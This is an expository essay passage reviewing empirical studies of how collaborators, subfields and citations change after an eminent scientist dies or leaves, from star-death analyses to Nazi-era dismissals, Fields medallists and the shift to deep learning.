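Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, examined the connection with shared ideas in more detail. They studied 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, and 9,263 pairs, each made up of one of these scientists and a co-author. They first measured the distance between journals by comparing which other journals each one cites, from 0 for identical citation patterns to 1 for no cited journals in common. They then defined the distance between two researchers as the average distance between the journals of their papers, taken over every pairing of a paper by one with a paper by the other, excluding their joint work.

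One study compared the closest 40% of co-authors and the most distant 15% with the 45% in between. After the death, the close group's journal-weighted output fell by about 18% relative to the middle group, and they published about 11% fewer papers that ranked among the top 15% by citations in their field and year. The distant group had no significant loss on either measure. But in the unweighted number of papers, both groups declined relative to the middle group, the close group by 11% and the distant group by 13.5%. The middle group's number of papers hardly changed.

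Si and Wang explain this by two things a colleague can provide. A close colleague understands the same problem deeply and helps improve the best papers. A distant one brings a skill the survivor lacks, as a statistician might to an immunologist, and without it some routine papers never get written. Co-authors at a middle distance might have a little of both, and perhaps manage more easily without either.

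Some of the results behind this explanation are weaker than others. When Si and Wang replaced their measure of distance with three others, the distant group's loss in number of papers remained, but the close group's losses mostly disappeared. They attribute this to the other measures putting many pairs in the wrong group. A formal test could not rule out that the loss rises or falls steadily with distance. The distant group also declined only relative to the middle group, with no clear long-run fall of its own.

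Their way of finding deaths may also matter. They searched for researchers whose annual output fell from more than twenty papers to fewer than three within two years, and then looked for obituaries. This method would have missed a star whose colleagues kept publishing their joint work for several years after the death, or a founder who had never published more than twenty papers in a year.

### Helpful colleagues

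Citation counts may be a poor guide to how much colleagues will miss a scientist. In *Reconceptualizing Stars* (2012), Alexander Oettl instead measured how helpful immunologists had been, using the acknowledgements in more than 50,000 articles in *The Journal of Immunology*. He called immunologists helpful if they had ever been in the top 20% in a year for the number of thanks they received, and productive if they had ever been in the top 5% for both citations and journal-weighted papers. He then matched each of 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008 with a similar one who had not. Of those who died, 35 were both helpful and productive, 28 were only helpful, 17 were only productive, and 69 were neither.

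The quality of co-authors' work, measured by journal, fell by 16% after the death of a scientist who was both helpful and productive, and by 14% after the death of one who was helpful but not especially productive. Both figures are relative to the deaths of the 69 scientists who were neither. The death of a productive but unhelpful scientist made no significant difference. Later papers by the co-authors of helpful scientists also received 22 to 27% fewer citations, but the number of papers fell no more than after other deaths.

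Oettl then sorted the acknowledgements by the kind of help they described. Co-authors lost most when the dead scientist had often given comments, criticism or advice. They lost somewhat less when the scientist had supplied cells or antibodies, and did not lose significantly more than others when the scientist had given technical help. A laboratory can find another supplier of antibodies in a few months, but it is harder to replace someone who reads a draft and sees that the question is wrong. This fits Servos's suggestion that a master's sense of which problems matter may be more important than technique.

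Oettl's results call for caution because people sometimes thank a powerful colleague out of politeness, and he could not always tell sudden deaths from expected ones. Seventeen people is also a very small sample for concluding that unhelpful stars are dispensable. He calculated his margins of error as if each star's many co-authors were separate cases, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Even so, the pattern he found, in which citations fell without an extra fall in the number of papers, would be easy to miss. A group that had lost its best critic could keep its members and its rate of publication while its work got worse.

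### Inventors and their teams

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied the deaths of inventors, most of whom were not stars. They linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. They compared 14,150 people who had shared a patent with one of the dead inventors with 13,350 who had shared one with the living counterparts. Eight years after the death, the dead inventors' collaborators earned 4% less than the comparison group, or about $7,000 a year, and their citation-weighted patent count was 15% lower.

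Their larger sample let them test explanations that had been hard to separate. The dead inventors' co-workers at the same firm who had not shared a patent with them had no loss and patented slightly more, perhaps because a place had opened up. The survivors' other co-inventors who had never worked with the dead inventor were also unaffected. The economists found no significant loss among inventors who had only cited the dead inventor's patents. The loss was limited to direct partners, and it was larger if the two had shared a large part of their patents, had worked together for longer or had done so recently.

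Most of the damage was to joint work. Survivors' patents fell by about 9% overall, but their patents without the dead inventor fell by only about 3%. Jaravel and colleagues call what was lost team-specific capital, meaning skill and knowledge useful only within a particular partnership. The evidence fitted better with an advantage that grows as partners learn from one project to the next how to work together than with one that comes from simply suiting each other, which should be there from the start. A survivor would therefore have to build it up again with a new partner, however able.

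This conflicts with the finding that frequent co-authors of star scientists lost no more than occasional ones. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that what a star passes on to co-authors may not depend much on how closely they work together, whereas the ordinary partners in their own data benefited mainly from joint work. If so, founders of small agendas probably play both roles. A founder who writes most papers with the same two colleagues supplies the group's ideas and is also a close working partner to each of them. Studies of star scientists' deaths would then underestimate the loss to those two, although no study has tested this directly.

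### Connections

Scientists also learn of new work through the people they know. Mohnen (2022), in *Stars and Brokers*, measured how much medical scientists depend on a co-author for access to researchers they could not otherwise reach. If a star who works with ten other groups dies, a colleague who has other links to nine of them loses one connection, while a colleague with no other links loses all ten. Among co-authors who had lost a star, a one-standard-deviation increase in this dependence was associated with a fall of about 10% in annual publications.

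Azoulay and colleagues had tested a related idea and found nothing significant, but they measured how central the star was in the whole network of elite scientists. A colleague who is also well connected may manage easily without a very central star. Mohnen's measure varies between colleagues of the same star, so it is more relevant to a group of successors, some of whom may know everyone while others know only the founder.

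Rajat Khanna's *Aftermath of a Tragedy* (2021) also concerns co-authors' productivity after a star dies. Si and Wang cite it and Mohnen's paper for the point that established researchers have wide experience and varied networks, which might make a lost colleague easier to replace. The evidence is mixed. In *Superstar Extinction* the loss shrank with the collaborator's career age and was indistinguishable from zero after about 25 years. But Si and Wang found no clear difference between senior and junior co-authors, and the most cited tenth declined more on average than the rest. They add that a group chosen for an exceptional record tends to decline afterwards anyway. Young researchers may still need the most support after a founder's exit, and small agendas often depend on them.

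### A collaborator's output and the agenda's fate

All these losses are in people's output, and a research agenda can do better or worse than the founder's collaborators. Most of the studies count papers or patents on any subject. Oettl counted only papers in immunology journals, so an immunologist who moved into cancer research and published just as much would appear less productive.

If the botanist's four colleagues in the earlier example published in crop science as often as they had published before, and in equally good journals, a difference-in-differences study would find no loss, even though nobody in the group still worked on her question. Similarly, close collaborators wrote 6% more papers with others after a star's death, but a count of papers doesn't show whether they found new partners for the same problems or turned to new problems.

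Agendas can also continue while the founder's collaborators become less productive. Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found that newcomers from other fields tended to fill the gap a star had left. Old collaborators may also continue the work while publishing less. Lyons and Solomon had the kind of long partnership with Gorenstein that Jaravel and colleagues found most harmful to lose. The second-generation proof still continued after his death, though it may have affected how much they published.

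## What happens to the field when a leading scientist dies

To find out whether anyone still works on a dead scientist's problems, one has to count the papers on the subject, whoever wrote them. Azoulay and colleagues did this for American life scientists in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, which tested Planck's remark that new scientific ideas prevail as their opponents die against everyday research. After a star's death, collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the star's subfields. People who had never worked with the star published more, and within five years they had made up the loss.

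### Drawing the boundaries

The economists started with 12,935 elite life scientists, chosen in much the same way as for *Superstar Extinction*, and identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61. This time the economists included deaths that colleagues could have expected. Of the 452 scientists, 229 died after a long illness and 185 died suddenly.

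The economists next had to decide which papers belonged to a star's subfield, the kind of choice that Chubin had warned could determine the answer. They used PubMed, the National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers, which can list the articles related to any given one. It scores two papers as similar when their titles, abstracts and subject terms have a lot in common, regardless of who cites or works with whom. The economists wanted to see how citation and collaboration changed, so using either to define the subfield would have been circular.

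They then took every paper that a star had published as last author in the last five years of the star's life, and treated the papers related to each one as a subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who died of cancer in 2003, had twelve such papers, and so twelve subfields. One of the papers, from 1998, was about how yeast forms spores, and PubMed returned 72 papers related to it.

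The 452 stars had 3,076 such subfields between them, most of them closer in scope to a single problem than to a discipline. The average subfield contained 76 papers by the year its star died. In almost a third of the years the economists observed, a subfield had no new papers. Half of the pairs of subfields belonging to the same star had no papers in common.

For comparison, the economists looked for papers from the same journal and year whose last author was a living star. They kept those with a similar number of authors and citations, and with a star within five years of the dead one's age, then defined a subfield around each in the same way. One match for Herskowitz's yeast paper was a study of how the hepatitis C virus behaves in the body, by the biophysicist Alan Perelson of Los Alamos National Laboratory. They ended up with 31,142 control subfields around 5,809 living stars, and assigned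 each control the date of death of the scientist whose subfield it matched.

Their regression predicts how many papers a subfield produces each year. It gives each subfield its own baseline and adjusts for the calendar year, because science as a whole keeps growing, and for the subfield's age, because interest in a topic usually rises and then fades. Another term accounts for changes common to both kinds of subfield around the date of death. The regression then estimates the extra change in subfields whose star actually died. The economists treated subfields of the same star as related when calculating margins of error, which avoids the fault noted earlier in Oettl's study.

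Finally, the economists sorted the papers by author. A collaborator was anyone who had co-authored a paper with the star before the death, on any subject, and everyone else in the subfield was a non-collaborator. The collaborator share, the fraction of a subfield's papers that came from collaborators, was about 11% when the star died. They left the star's own papers out of every count.

### Who wrote less and who wrote more

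After a leading scientist died, collaborators' papers in the subfield fell by 20.7% relative to the matched subfields, while non-collaborators' papers rose by 8.6%. Because non-collaborators had been writing nearly 90% of the papers, the total rose by 5.2%. The data are consistent with anything from no change in the total to a rise of about 11%. The same percentage changes would have shrunk a subfield where collaborators wrote a large share of the papers, as they do in many small subfields.

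The fall in collaborators' papers and the rise in non-collaborators' papers both grew from year to year. Five years after a death, the non-collaborators' gain fully offset the collaborators' loss, and neither change showed signs of reversing. Before the death, the two sets of subfields had followed similar trends. Non-collaborators' papers increased after both sudden and expected deaths. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, also shifted. The number of grants behind collaborators' papers fell by about 23%, and the number behind non-collaborators' papers rose by about 12%.

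The collaborators' loss is much larger than in *Superstar Extinction*, which found that their papers written without the star fell by only about 5%. But *Superstar Extinction* counted their papers on every subject, while this study counts only those on the star's subjects. The samples also differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that, like the botanist's colleagues in the earlier example, many collaborators moved to other problems instead of giving up research.

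"Growth" here means growth relative to the comparison subfields. In the raw counts, activity in both sets of subfields peaked about two years before the death, or the matching date, and then declined, though more slowly in those that had lost a star. This decline is probably to be expected, since each subfield is a set of papers gathered around a single article, and the topic of any one article goes out of date. Someone working in a subfield that had lost a star would usually have seen fewer papers each year, and could not have known that the decline would have been steeper if the star had lived.

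Two features of the counting also make the recovery look somewhat more complete than it was. The counts exclude the star's own papers, so "offset" means that newcomers replaced the collaborators' lost papers, not the star's. The economists could also identify authors only if they had a post at an American medical school or an NIH grant, so a long-standing partner in Stockholm or at a drug company would count as a non-collaborator. The same rule applies to the control subfields, which reduces the bias, but some apparent newcomers may have known the star well.

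### What the newcomers worked on

The economists defined a subfield as the papers that resemble one of the star's papers, so their counts cannot show how many people left the star's topics altogether for new ones. Within the subfields, newcomers worked on the main topics. When the economists split each subfield by similarity to the star's paper, papers by non-collaborators rose by 9.5% in the closer half and did not change significantly in the more distant half.

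After the star's death, the extra papers in the subfield drew on a different literature. The number of papers citing earlier work in the subfield did not increase, while the number citing none rose by about 14%. The number of papers that did not cite the star rose by about 16%, and the number that did rose by 8%, so the star's work remained in use. The extra papers also tended to cite recent research and to carry combinations of subject terms that had recently come into use.

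Someone who writes about a problem without citing any of its own small literature may have found a better approach, or may not have read that literature. Later citations to these papers favour the first explanation. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the bottom three quarters by citations, measured against all biomedical papers of the same year, did not increase significantly. The number between the 75th and 95th percentiles rose by about 13%, the number between the 95th and 99th by 26%, and the number in the top 1% by 38%. Citations can follow fashion, but it would be odd for careless work to receive so many.

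Authors with little or no previous work in the subfield accounted for most of the growth, although the economists had expected the star's rivals within the subfield to take over. The economists calculated what fraction of each author's previous papers belonged to the subfield, and for about half of the papers it was zero. Only about 1% of the papers were by someone publishing for the first time. Because the subfields are narrow, some of the outsiders may have come from a neighbouring problem, but the result held when the economists counted previous work in any of the star's subfields.

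By a standard measure of disruption, the newcomers' papers added ideas without displacing the star's work. The measure is based on whether later papers that cite a piece of work also cite the work it drew on.

The star's questions outlived the star, at least in the sense that people kept publishing on the same topics, but the approach shifted because the new authors had read different things. The study does not record whether anyone kept using the star's techniques, and working assumptions are even harder to identify from a list of references. This is a good outcome if the founder wanted the problem solved, but less so if the founder wanted it solved in a particular way, because most of the people who would have insisted on that way were now writing less about it.

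### What had kept newcomers out

If outsiders came in after a death, something may have been keeping them out before. Few of the stars held positions that gave them direct power over grants or journals. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH panel that judged grant applications, and only three had edited a journal. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) quotes Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science at Carnegie Mellon University, on the appeal of blaming powerful stars: "It's very comforting to imagine there's some evildoer behind the scenes".

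The economists therefore looked at who the star was, how closely knit the subfield was, and what positions the collaborators held. For each measure, they compared subfields below the median with those above it. The table gives the change in non-collaborators' papers after the star's death, and "n.s." marks estimates that are not statistically significant, meaning the true change could easily be zero. The last six rows cover only the subfields of the more highly cited half of the stars, because hardly anyone new had entered the other subfields.

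| Measure | Below the median | Above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | 3.7% (n.s.) | 13.3% |
| Star's number of papers | 6.1% (n.s.) | 12.3% |
| Star's NIH funding | 1.4% (n.s.) | 17.6% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | 6.5% | 13.1% |
| Similarity of the subfield's papers to the star's | 22.4% | 6.9% (n.s.) |
| Share of references that stay within the subfield | 17.5% | 10.1% |
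| Cliquishness of co-authorship | 13.8% | 6.6% (n.s.) |
| Editorials by the star's collaborators | 15.8% | 9.0% (n.s.) |
| Collaborators on NIH grant panels | 14.3% | −7.5% (n.s.) |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19.0% | 8.8% (n.s.) |

More newcomers entered a field after the death of a more eminent star, whichever measure of eminence was used. The economists infer that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star, even one who did nothing to stop them. Ordinary competition might explain the pattern equally well. An outsider who takes up a problem that the best laboratory in the world is working on will probably finish second, so it is sensible to work on something else until that laboratory closes. It is impossible to tell from the data whether outsiders were afraid of challenging the star or of being beaten to the result.

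Three of the measures concern how coherent the subfield was. Fewer newcomers entered subfields where the papers were very similar to one another, where authors mostly cited the subfield's own literature, and where they mostly wrote with one another's co-authors. Azoulay and colleagues state that none of these differences is statistically significant, and note only that all three point in the same direction.

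Entry was also weaker where more of the collaborators had sat on grant panels, where they held more of the subfield's funding, and where they had written more editorials, which the economists used as a rough sign of journal editorship. The economists describe these results as consistent but not always statistically significant. The most striking one, a 7.5% fall in entry where collaborators had sat on panels, comes from only 1,552 of the 16,890 subfields and could easily be due to chance.

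The measures in the table are related, since a star with many papers usually has many citations and grants. The agreement among the ten findings is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In each of the first four rows, the margins of error for the less and more eminent halves overlap, though only slightly for funding. Eminence and cliquishness are also not random in the way a death is, so a subfield where collaborators hold the money may differ from others in ways that would discourage newcomers anyway. The economists themselves say that these comparisons show correlations, not causes.

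*The Social Abduction of Science* (2021), a paper on how new ideas cross between fields, interprets the result as a sign that conservative forces resist potential contributions from outsiders, and that sometimes only death ends this resistance. This goes beyond the evidence, because outsiders may stay away without having met any resistance, and the evidence that collaborators keep them away after a leading scientist dies is the weakest in the original paper.

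The conditions that would help a founder's successors keep an agenda unchanged, such as shared assumptions, close co-authorship and control of the money, are the ones under which fewer outsiders seem to arrive. In an established subfield with many potential newcomers, keeping the agenda unchanged might not be worth having fewer of them join. The economists also found that entry was strongest where the star's output had been losing momentum in the last years of life, so in some cases the alternative to newcomers was a programme that had already begun to slow.

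### Whether science gains, and in which fields

Azoulay and colleagues followed the newcomers' whole careers and found that the newcomers' total numbers of papers and grants did not change. Their extra work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Nobody has measured what those other subfields lost, so it is unknown whether science as a whole benefits when a star dies.

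The American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019), a summary for general readers, suggests that scientists who reach the top "may overstay their welcome". The paper it summarizes makes a more guarded case. It compares the newcomers' work with the star's last few years, which were often not the best. According to the paper, most stars probably did more good than harm over a whole career, and many of today's newcomers may become the next stars and decline in the same way. The paper draws no firm policy conclusions, but Azoulay told Inside Higher Ed that the finding was a reason for journal editors and funders to think harder about whom they support, and certainly not a reason to get rid of senior scientists.

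Azoulay and colleagues caution that a leader who keeps outsiders away may be useful when a field is just beginning, because people who share assumptions and methods can build on one another's results. The prospect of shaping a field may also help persuade people to take the risk of starting one. They cannot test either idea with their data, since the stars they studied had long careers and worked in a discipline that had settled its basic framework decades before. A founder three years into an agenda that nobody else understands might be doing something quite different from a 61-year-old professor with 138 papers, even if both discourage outsiders.

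Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields that are organised differently. Biomedical research ranges from small teams to trials that involve many institutions, but most of its researchers work in small, nearly independent subfields within a very large profession. American medical schools alone had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so there were always researchers in nearby subfields who could move in. Few life scientists work in teams as small as those in pure mathematics or as large as those in particle physics. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, because insiders control access to it. They expect the field to change hands more easily where people work alone or in very small groups. They leave open what would happen in industrial research.

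They could test only a little of this. About a tenth of their subfields relied heavily on clinical trials, which need large organisations to run them. The estimates for those subfields were about the same size as for the others, but too imprecise to be significant. The history of the finite simple groups does not fit the prediction for small research communities well. Gorenstein's rewriting of the classification stayed with his two co-authors, though a problem that already had an answer may have attracted few newcomers. In invariant theory, newcomers eventually brought methods from outside, but in some parts of the subject they took decades to arrive rather than five years.

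### Citations after death

The founder's published results can also outlive the founder. A death could reduce the attention they get, because scientists promote their own papers in lectures, seminars and introductions to later papers, and all that stops. But it could also increase that attention, because colleagues may start promoting the papers instead. The sociologists Gladys and Kurt Lang described this second effect among etchers. When Elizabeth Fyfe, a promising young British etcher, died of tuberculosis in 1933, her work outlasted that of better-known artists because her friends, teachers and dealer organised exhibitions and had her plates printed.

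*Death of the salesman but not the sales force* (Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan, 2019) tested whether scientists' deaths change how often their papers are cited, using 720 elite life scientists who died between 1969 and 2003. A death cannot change the quality of a paper already in print, so if readers judged papers on quality alone, an author's death should not affect citations. The study compared 27,147 of the dead scientists' papers with 454,599 papers by 8,326 living ones, matched for date, number of authors, earlier citations and the career stage of the last author. For example, a 1993 paper by Herskowitz, one of the scientists who died, had 218 citations by the end of 2002, and a matched paper by the Stanford pathologist Gerald Crabtree had 214.

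Citations to the dead scientists' papers rose by 7.4% relative to the living scientists' papers. As with the subfields, the gain is relative, because citations still fall after a scientist dies and colleagues' efforts only slow the fall. Living scientists' citations also fall from their late fifties, but more slowly. The gain was clearest in the first three or four years, then shrank and became harder to measure.

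The abstract of the published paper emphasises the gain for scientists who died young, and there is some support for this. Citations rose by 8.1% for scientists who died before 65 and by about 7% for those who died later, but the second estimate was not significant. The difference between the two groups was significant only among sudden deaths, where the younger scientists gained about 11% and the older ones about 3%. Among expected deaths, the older scientists gained more. Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan suggest that colleagues find a sudden death at a young age especially tragic, so more of them act. This is plausible but does not explain why older scientists gained more after expected deaths.

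The gains were very uneven across each scientist's papers:

| Papers, by citations before the death | Change in citations |
|---|---|
| Least-cited tenth of the scientist's papers | +91% |
| Middle half | No change |
| Most-cited tenth | +19% |
| Top 1% of all biomedical papers | +17% |

The 91% increase started from a very small number, so the neglected papers still had few citations. If a death had only made people admire the scientist more, they could have cited the famous papers more and left the rest alone. The large proportional gain for neglected papers suggests that citations also rise because colleagues draw attention to work that others had never noticed, and that some of this work deserved to be better known.

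To see who promoted the scientists' work, the researchers collected 5,850 journal articles that honoured one of them, such as obituaries, interviews and volumes of essays. Nearly half of the dead scientists received at least one between a year before their death and four years after it, compared with 6% of the living scientists around the matching date. The people who wrote about the dead had usually been their co-authors or students, or had worked in the same subfield or institution. The citations that followed came from a much wider group of people.

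The researchers also forecast each paper's later citations from its record before the death. Relative to that forecast, papers by scientists who received tributes from colleagues did better than papers by those who did not, and accounting for the tributes removed around 40% of the difference between dead and living scientists. The share was 37% when the researchers excluded citations from the first five years and from co-authors and the writers of tributes, to avoid counting the obituaries' own reference lists. They call this only suggestive. Colleagues tend to write more about scientists whose work is better or more useful, and that work might have gained citations anyway.

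Having many co-authors also seemed to help. Papers by scientists with an above-average number of co-authors gained 13%, while papers by the others had no significant gain. Papers by scientists who had rarely cited their own unrelated work, which the researchers took as a sign of modesty, gained about twice as much as papers by habitual self-citers, but this difference was not significant.

The two studies' findings are compatible. A star's death reduces the number of papers that collaborators write in the subfield, but some of those collaborators also promote the star's earlier work. This could even help attract newcomers, since an obituary also draws attention to the problems the star worked on. Neither study tests that, and newcomers' tendency not to cite the star counts against it. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023), a later citation study of how attention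 to biomedical subfields changes, controls for star deaths. But it uses the same subfields, so it is not an independent check.

Azoulay, Wahlen and Zuckerman Sivan caution that they studied only eminent scientists. A less famous scientist might leave more neglected papers for colleagues to bring to attention, but have fewer colleagues to write about them and fewer journals willing to publish the articles. The founder of a small agenda is likely to be in that position, and most of the people who could explain why the early papers mattered would probably be among the few who now have to find new jobs.

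## When the founder leaves instead of dying

Most founders who stop leading an agenda are still alive, including those who have left agendas in alignment. Unlike scientists who die suddenly, they have moved, changed topic or lost confidence in the approach, often for reasons connected with the agenda. Comparing the agenda before and after they leave therefore mixes the effect of their absence with that of whatever made them leave.

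Suppose the botanist in the earlier example moved to another university instead of dying. Her group published ten, nine and eight papers on mosses in the three years before she left, and four in the year after. The earlier average was nine, so her departure seems to have reduced output by five papers a year. But output was already falling by one paper a year and would probably have reached seven anyway, which reduces the apparent loss to three. She also took a grant and two students with her, and they published two moss papers at the new university, so the subfield lost only one paper a year. Even that loss may not be due to her absence, because she might have left knowing that the main funder was about to stop funding moss research.

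Difference-in-differences does not solve this last problem, because founders act on information that has not yet affected publications, such as a failed experiment. An economist could find another group with the same record of ten, nine and eight papers whose leader stayed, but that leader may have stayed because the funding was safe, so the two groups can have quite different prospects. The error can also run the other way. Delbrück was able to leave phage research because it could continue without him, and a study of founders like him would make leaving look harmless.

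A living founder can also keep influencing the agenda. She may answer her successors' questions for years, which reduces the loss from her departure. Or she may publish objections to the work, steer students away from it and tell funders it is not worth their money. Newcomers entered subfields after eminent scientists died, but they might hesitate if the scientist had only changed topic and could come back.

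### Professors dismissed in Nazi Germany

The best evidence on departures comes from scientists who were forced out. In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law to expel Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most German professors. By the end of 1934 the universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. The 41 were 43 years old on average, compared with 50 for those who stayed. They were also more productive, and had written almost a third of all 224 professors' recent papers in leading journals.

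Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematics professors and Berlin lost five of its 13, while Hamburg and Munich lost none. When the education minister asked David Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics was doing in Göttingen without its Jewish professors, Hilbert replied that there was "really none any more."

The dismissals were based on ancestry and politics, so they were unrelated to how anyone's research was progressing. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used them to estimate how much doctoral students depend on their professors. He traced the careers of all 690 people who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938. He scored each professor by adding up the citations to the articles they had published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932 and dividing by eight, the number of years. A department's quality in a given year was the average score of its professors.

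Waldinger then compared how students' outcomes changed after 1933 in departments with and without dismissals. The table gives his estimates of how much a student would gain or lose if faculty quality were one standard deviation higher or lower.

| Outcome for doctoral students | Average | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
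| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | 16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 |

These losses are large, each slightly more than half of the average. Students of highly cited professors suffered most, according to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010). Most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once and could hardly keep supervising students in Germany, even unofficially. The results held when Waldinger left out the Jewish students, whom the regime was also persecuting.

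The estimates apply only to the loss of distinguished teachers. The technical university in Aachen lost three of its seven mathematicians, but the average quality of its mathematicians rose because the three had scored lower than those who stayed. The worst-hit departments lost several people at once, and most of the vacancies stayed open for years. A university that loses one founder in ordinary times can appoint a replacement, so its students would probably lose less than those in Göttingen did.

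The scientists who stayed in Germany were much less affected. Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that losing good colleagues in their department reduced scientists' output, even when those colleagues had the same specialism, such as theoretical physics. Losing a co-author of average quality did reduce output, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Mathematicians wrote too few papers together for him to test this.

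As in the studies of deaths, colleagues at the same institution lost little after the dismissals and co-authors lost more. But only co-authors who had published with the dismissed scientist in the previous four years were affected. In *Superstar Extinction*, by contrast, the average collaborator had last published with the star nine years before the death and still became less productive. Waldinger's result is closer to the one for inventors, who lost most when they had worked together recently.

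Students and colleagues may have fared differently because established scientists already had their own problems to work on and could discuss them by letter. Waldinger notes that German scientists often wrote to each other and that many of their collaborations were between departments. A doctoral student needs someone nearby to suggest a topic and read drafts. If the same is true of a small research agenda, its students will need help before its established researchers do when the founder leaves.

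Like the studies of collaborators after a death, Waldinger's measured people's careers and output, not whether their agendas survived. Those agendas could continue abroad. Richard Courant, whom the Nazis dismissed from Göttingen, later founded a mathematical institute at New York University that is now named after him. A study of German universities alone would miss the part of Göttingen's loss that New York gained.

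### What Fields medallists did next

Voluntary changes of topic are harder to study because they have no outside cause like the 1933 law. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) uses the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, as a partial substitute. The medal gives its winners the standing to try something new, and luck helps decide who wins because the committee awards it only every four years, to two to four people, and nobody over 40 qualifies. Oded Schramm, who the *New York Times* said would almost certainly have won, was born about three weeks too early to be eligible for the 2002 medal.

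Borjas and Doran compared 47 medallists with 43 contenders, who had won other major prizes and whose early work was highly cited. Both groups published three to four papers a year until the medal year, which for contenders was the last year they could have won. After that, medallists published about 1.4 fewer papers a year than the comparison with contenders predicted. Some contenders had won the Abel or Wolf Prize, which often comes late in a career and might favour people who stayed productive, but the result was similar when Borjas and Doran excluded everyone with either prize.

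Borjas and Doran also examined what the papers were about, using the 73 fields into which the American Mathematical Society (AMS) sorts papers. They counted each mathematician's two main fields before the medal year, plus up to 15 closely related fields for each, as familiar territory. Before the medal year, both groups published about 5% of their papers outside it. Afterwards, contenders published 10% outside it and medallists 25%.

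A paper in an unfamiliar field took about 0.2 years longer to produce. Borjas and Doran estimated that the Fields Medal raised the share of such papers by about 15 percentage points, or 0.6 papers a year for someone who writes four. At 0.2 years each, the extra preparation took up about 12% of a medallist's year. By one of Borjas and Doran's estimates output fell by 24%, so trying new subjects accounts for roughly half of the fall. The calculation is rough, and they suspect that some of the rest came from medallists taking more leisure.

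The Fields medallists could leave their old subjects without thinking badly of them. Stephen Smale turned from topology to the mathematics of chaos, and David Mumford, whose book had revived invariant theory, moved to the mathematics of vision. The medallists also took on slightly fewer doctoral students than expected, and those students went on to publish less. An agenda could therefore lose potential successors just when a prize had brought it the most attention. Borjas and Doran did not follow the fields that the medallists left, so they could not tell whether this happened.

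### The cost of switching and the cost of staying

Changing topic can set back researchers who are less secure than Fields medallists. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill and colleagues reported that work tends to have less impact the further its authors move from what they did before. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) examines American scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China. As relations between the two countries worsened, these scientists found it harder to get funding, and many changed topic in response. Those changes were also associated with lower citation impact.

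Changing disciplines can carry a penalty even for people with little reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found an admissions penalty for applicants to doctoral programmes outside their own discipline. The penalty was about three-quarters smaller when one of the applicant's recommendation letters came from someone who had published in the new discipline, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. Applicants from other disciplines who enrolled were less likely than other students to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work. Small research agendas often recruit from other disciplines, so when a founder leaves, outsiders may also lose the recommendation that helped them get in.

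Staying can do harm too. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) studied researchers in machine learning, the study of systems that learn from data. In 2012 a program called AlexNet far outperformed its rivals at recognising images, and deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, soon displaced the field's dominant statistical methods. Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 researchers who had published at one of the two leading conferences in the preceding decade. They scored each researcher's persistence from 0 to 100 by comparing the meaning of the titles and abstracts of that year's papers with those of the researcher's earlier papers, so someone who applied deep learning to an old problem counted as having moved. They measured impact by a paper's citation rank among all papers at the same conference that year.

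More persistent researchers published more papers both before and after the change in 2012. After it, a persistence score ten points higher was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year but a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower. The citation gap was close to zero until 2015, then widened until 2022. Researchers who continued with the older methods would therefore have seen little difference in citations for about three years, while still publishing more than colleagues who had moved. Successors who judged their agenda by its output could have missed the growing citation gap.

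Bao and colleagues concluded that about a fifth of the penalty arose because persistent researchers had been working on topics that were going out of fashion. The remainder is modest and depends on the method. When they matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar careers before 2013, the persistent ones published 0.84 more papers a year, but the difference in citation rank was only about one percentile point and not statistically significant. Researchers chose whether to persist, and those who moved furthest may have had skills that suited deep learning. Those who had published the most were the least likely to change direction, perhaps because they had the most output to lose.

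These results do not necessarily contradict the pivot penalty. Machine-learning researchers who took up deep learning moved along with their whole field, including their readers and reviewers, whereas someone who changes topic alone has to find a new audience. So a founder's successors might do well to keep their topic while the subfield is stable and adapt when its methods change. Bao and colleagues warn against applying their result widely, since few fields change as quickly as machine learning did.

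### Thurston and the study of foliations

A foliation divides a space into layers that fit together smoothly. William Thurston compared them to the stripes of a fabric, but infinitely thin. Such stripes can cover the surface of a doughnut but not that of a ball. Georges Reeb began the theory with his 1948 thesis, and by the early 1970s the university at Orsay, near Paris, was one of its main centres. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos (2019), in *W. P. Thurston and French Mathematics*, recall that Thurston visited Orsay in 1972, the year of his doctorate, and solved all the major open problems on foliations within four or five years. One of his theorems settled which closed spaces, of any dimension, can have a foliation with layers one dimension lower than the space. The Orsay foliations group disappeared, and the field stagnated.

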